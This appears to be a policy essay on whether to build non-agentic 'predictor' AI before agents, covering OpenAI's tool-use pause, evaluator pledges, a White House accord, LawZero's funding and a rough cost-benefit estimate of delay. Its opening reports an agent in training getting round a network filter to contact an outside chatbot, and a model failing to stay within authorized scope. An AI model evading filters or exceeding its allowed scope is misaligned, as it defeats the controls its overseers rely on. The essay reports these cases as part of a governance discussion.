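OpenAI came closer to distinguishing tools from agents in September, after an agent in training got round a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". Read literally, this would let a model answer questions but not act, which is almost the same distinction. The Associated Press described it only as a pause in training the latest models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the condition for restarting was better security, and the company itself would decide when that condition was met.

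The same month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This case involved a test and a consequence for failing it, and it shows that a company will sometimes give up a product over safety. But no independent judge assessed the results, and a company under more financial pressure might have read them differently.

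Dario Amodei, who took part in Karnofsky and Tallinn's 2011 phone call and now heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with enough access could see whether a company had connected a predictor to tools, so they might help with staging, though Amodei did not propose them for that purpose. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a standards body.

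On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and none of its measures depends on whether a system acts or only answers questions, so a company could comply fully and still release a stronger agent.

By the time CBS News interviewed Bengio, Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and shareholders may make it harder to delay a profitable product. In the interview, Bengio called for a stop to building ever more capable systems, but said how best to slow down was still open for discussion. His public position now goes further than asking developers to build predictors before agents. He wants the whole race to stop, with treaties and democratic oversight like those for nuclear weapons, and sees LawZero's predictor as one part of the answer.

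### Who pays for the delay?

Holding back agents would delay whatever good they could do. Aguirre admits in *Engineering the future* that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone will still benefit if people wait until agents are safe, whereas a disaster can't be undone. This argument is incomplete, because people who die in the meantime won't benefit.

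Whether to delay stronger agents and work with predictors first depends largely on how much the delay would lower the risk of disaster. About 60 million people die each year. If stronger agents would prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about one in 2,700. Someone who thinks the risk is a few per cent, and that a year of work with predictors would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay, but not if they think the risk is negligible or that waiting won't reduce it.

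The 5% is probably too high an estimate of what agents would add, since drug design mostly doesn't need them. Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to get the rewards of AI. That seems true of medicine but much less true of driving, where delaying agents would mean more crashes that driverless cars could have prevented. Rules that exempt narrow agents, as Aguirre's do, would avoid most of that harm.

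Rivals who ignore the rules are a more serious problem. If careful developers have a six-month lead and stop, somebody less careful will have the strongest agents within six months. Aguirre wants at least the United States and China to each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then to make an agreement they can verify. He argues that a race between them would only determine which country loses control first. This won't persuade a government that believes it can control what it builds. Cohen also suggested treaties to Kraus, along with controls on hardware exports to countries that are unlikely to keep one.

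Export controls and chip licences work best against large training runs. They work less well against someone who steals a trained predictor, because running it takes far less computing than training it, and the thief needs only to add the loop that turns it into an agent. Bengio warned CBS News that models can leak and methods can be copied. A country that followed the staged plan would therefore have to guard its best predictor almost as closely as it would guard an agent.

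If developers build agents first, Bengio and colleagues would fall back on using the predictor as a guardrail, the use that LawZero's September announcement lists first. A late predictor would still be worth having, but it would come too late to help design those agents, and their developers would have to agree to use it.

Guarding the predictor closely gives whoever holds it power over everyone who doesn't. Releasing it to everyone would spread that power, but users could remove the guardrail. Aguirre suggests public or non-profit development under democratic oversight, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. LawZero is a non-profit partly because of this concern, and according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the structure is meant to protect it from market and government pressure.

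LawZero's largest backers are now two governments, and ministers from both described the funding as a way to strengthen their country's sovereignty over AI. The governments may never ask for anything improper, but a government that has paid for the world's most accurate adviser will want to use it, including on questions about its rivals. Like LawZero, OpenAI began as a non-profit, in 2015, and it opened a for-profit arm four years later. Bengio told TIME that LawZero had the benefit of that hindsight, and that he wanted governments to share in running it. Several governments with a veto over each other's use would be safer than one, but they would take longer to decide when to open the gate.
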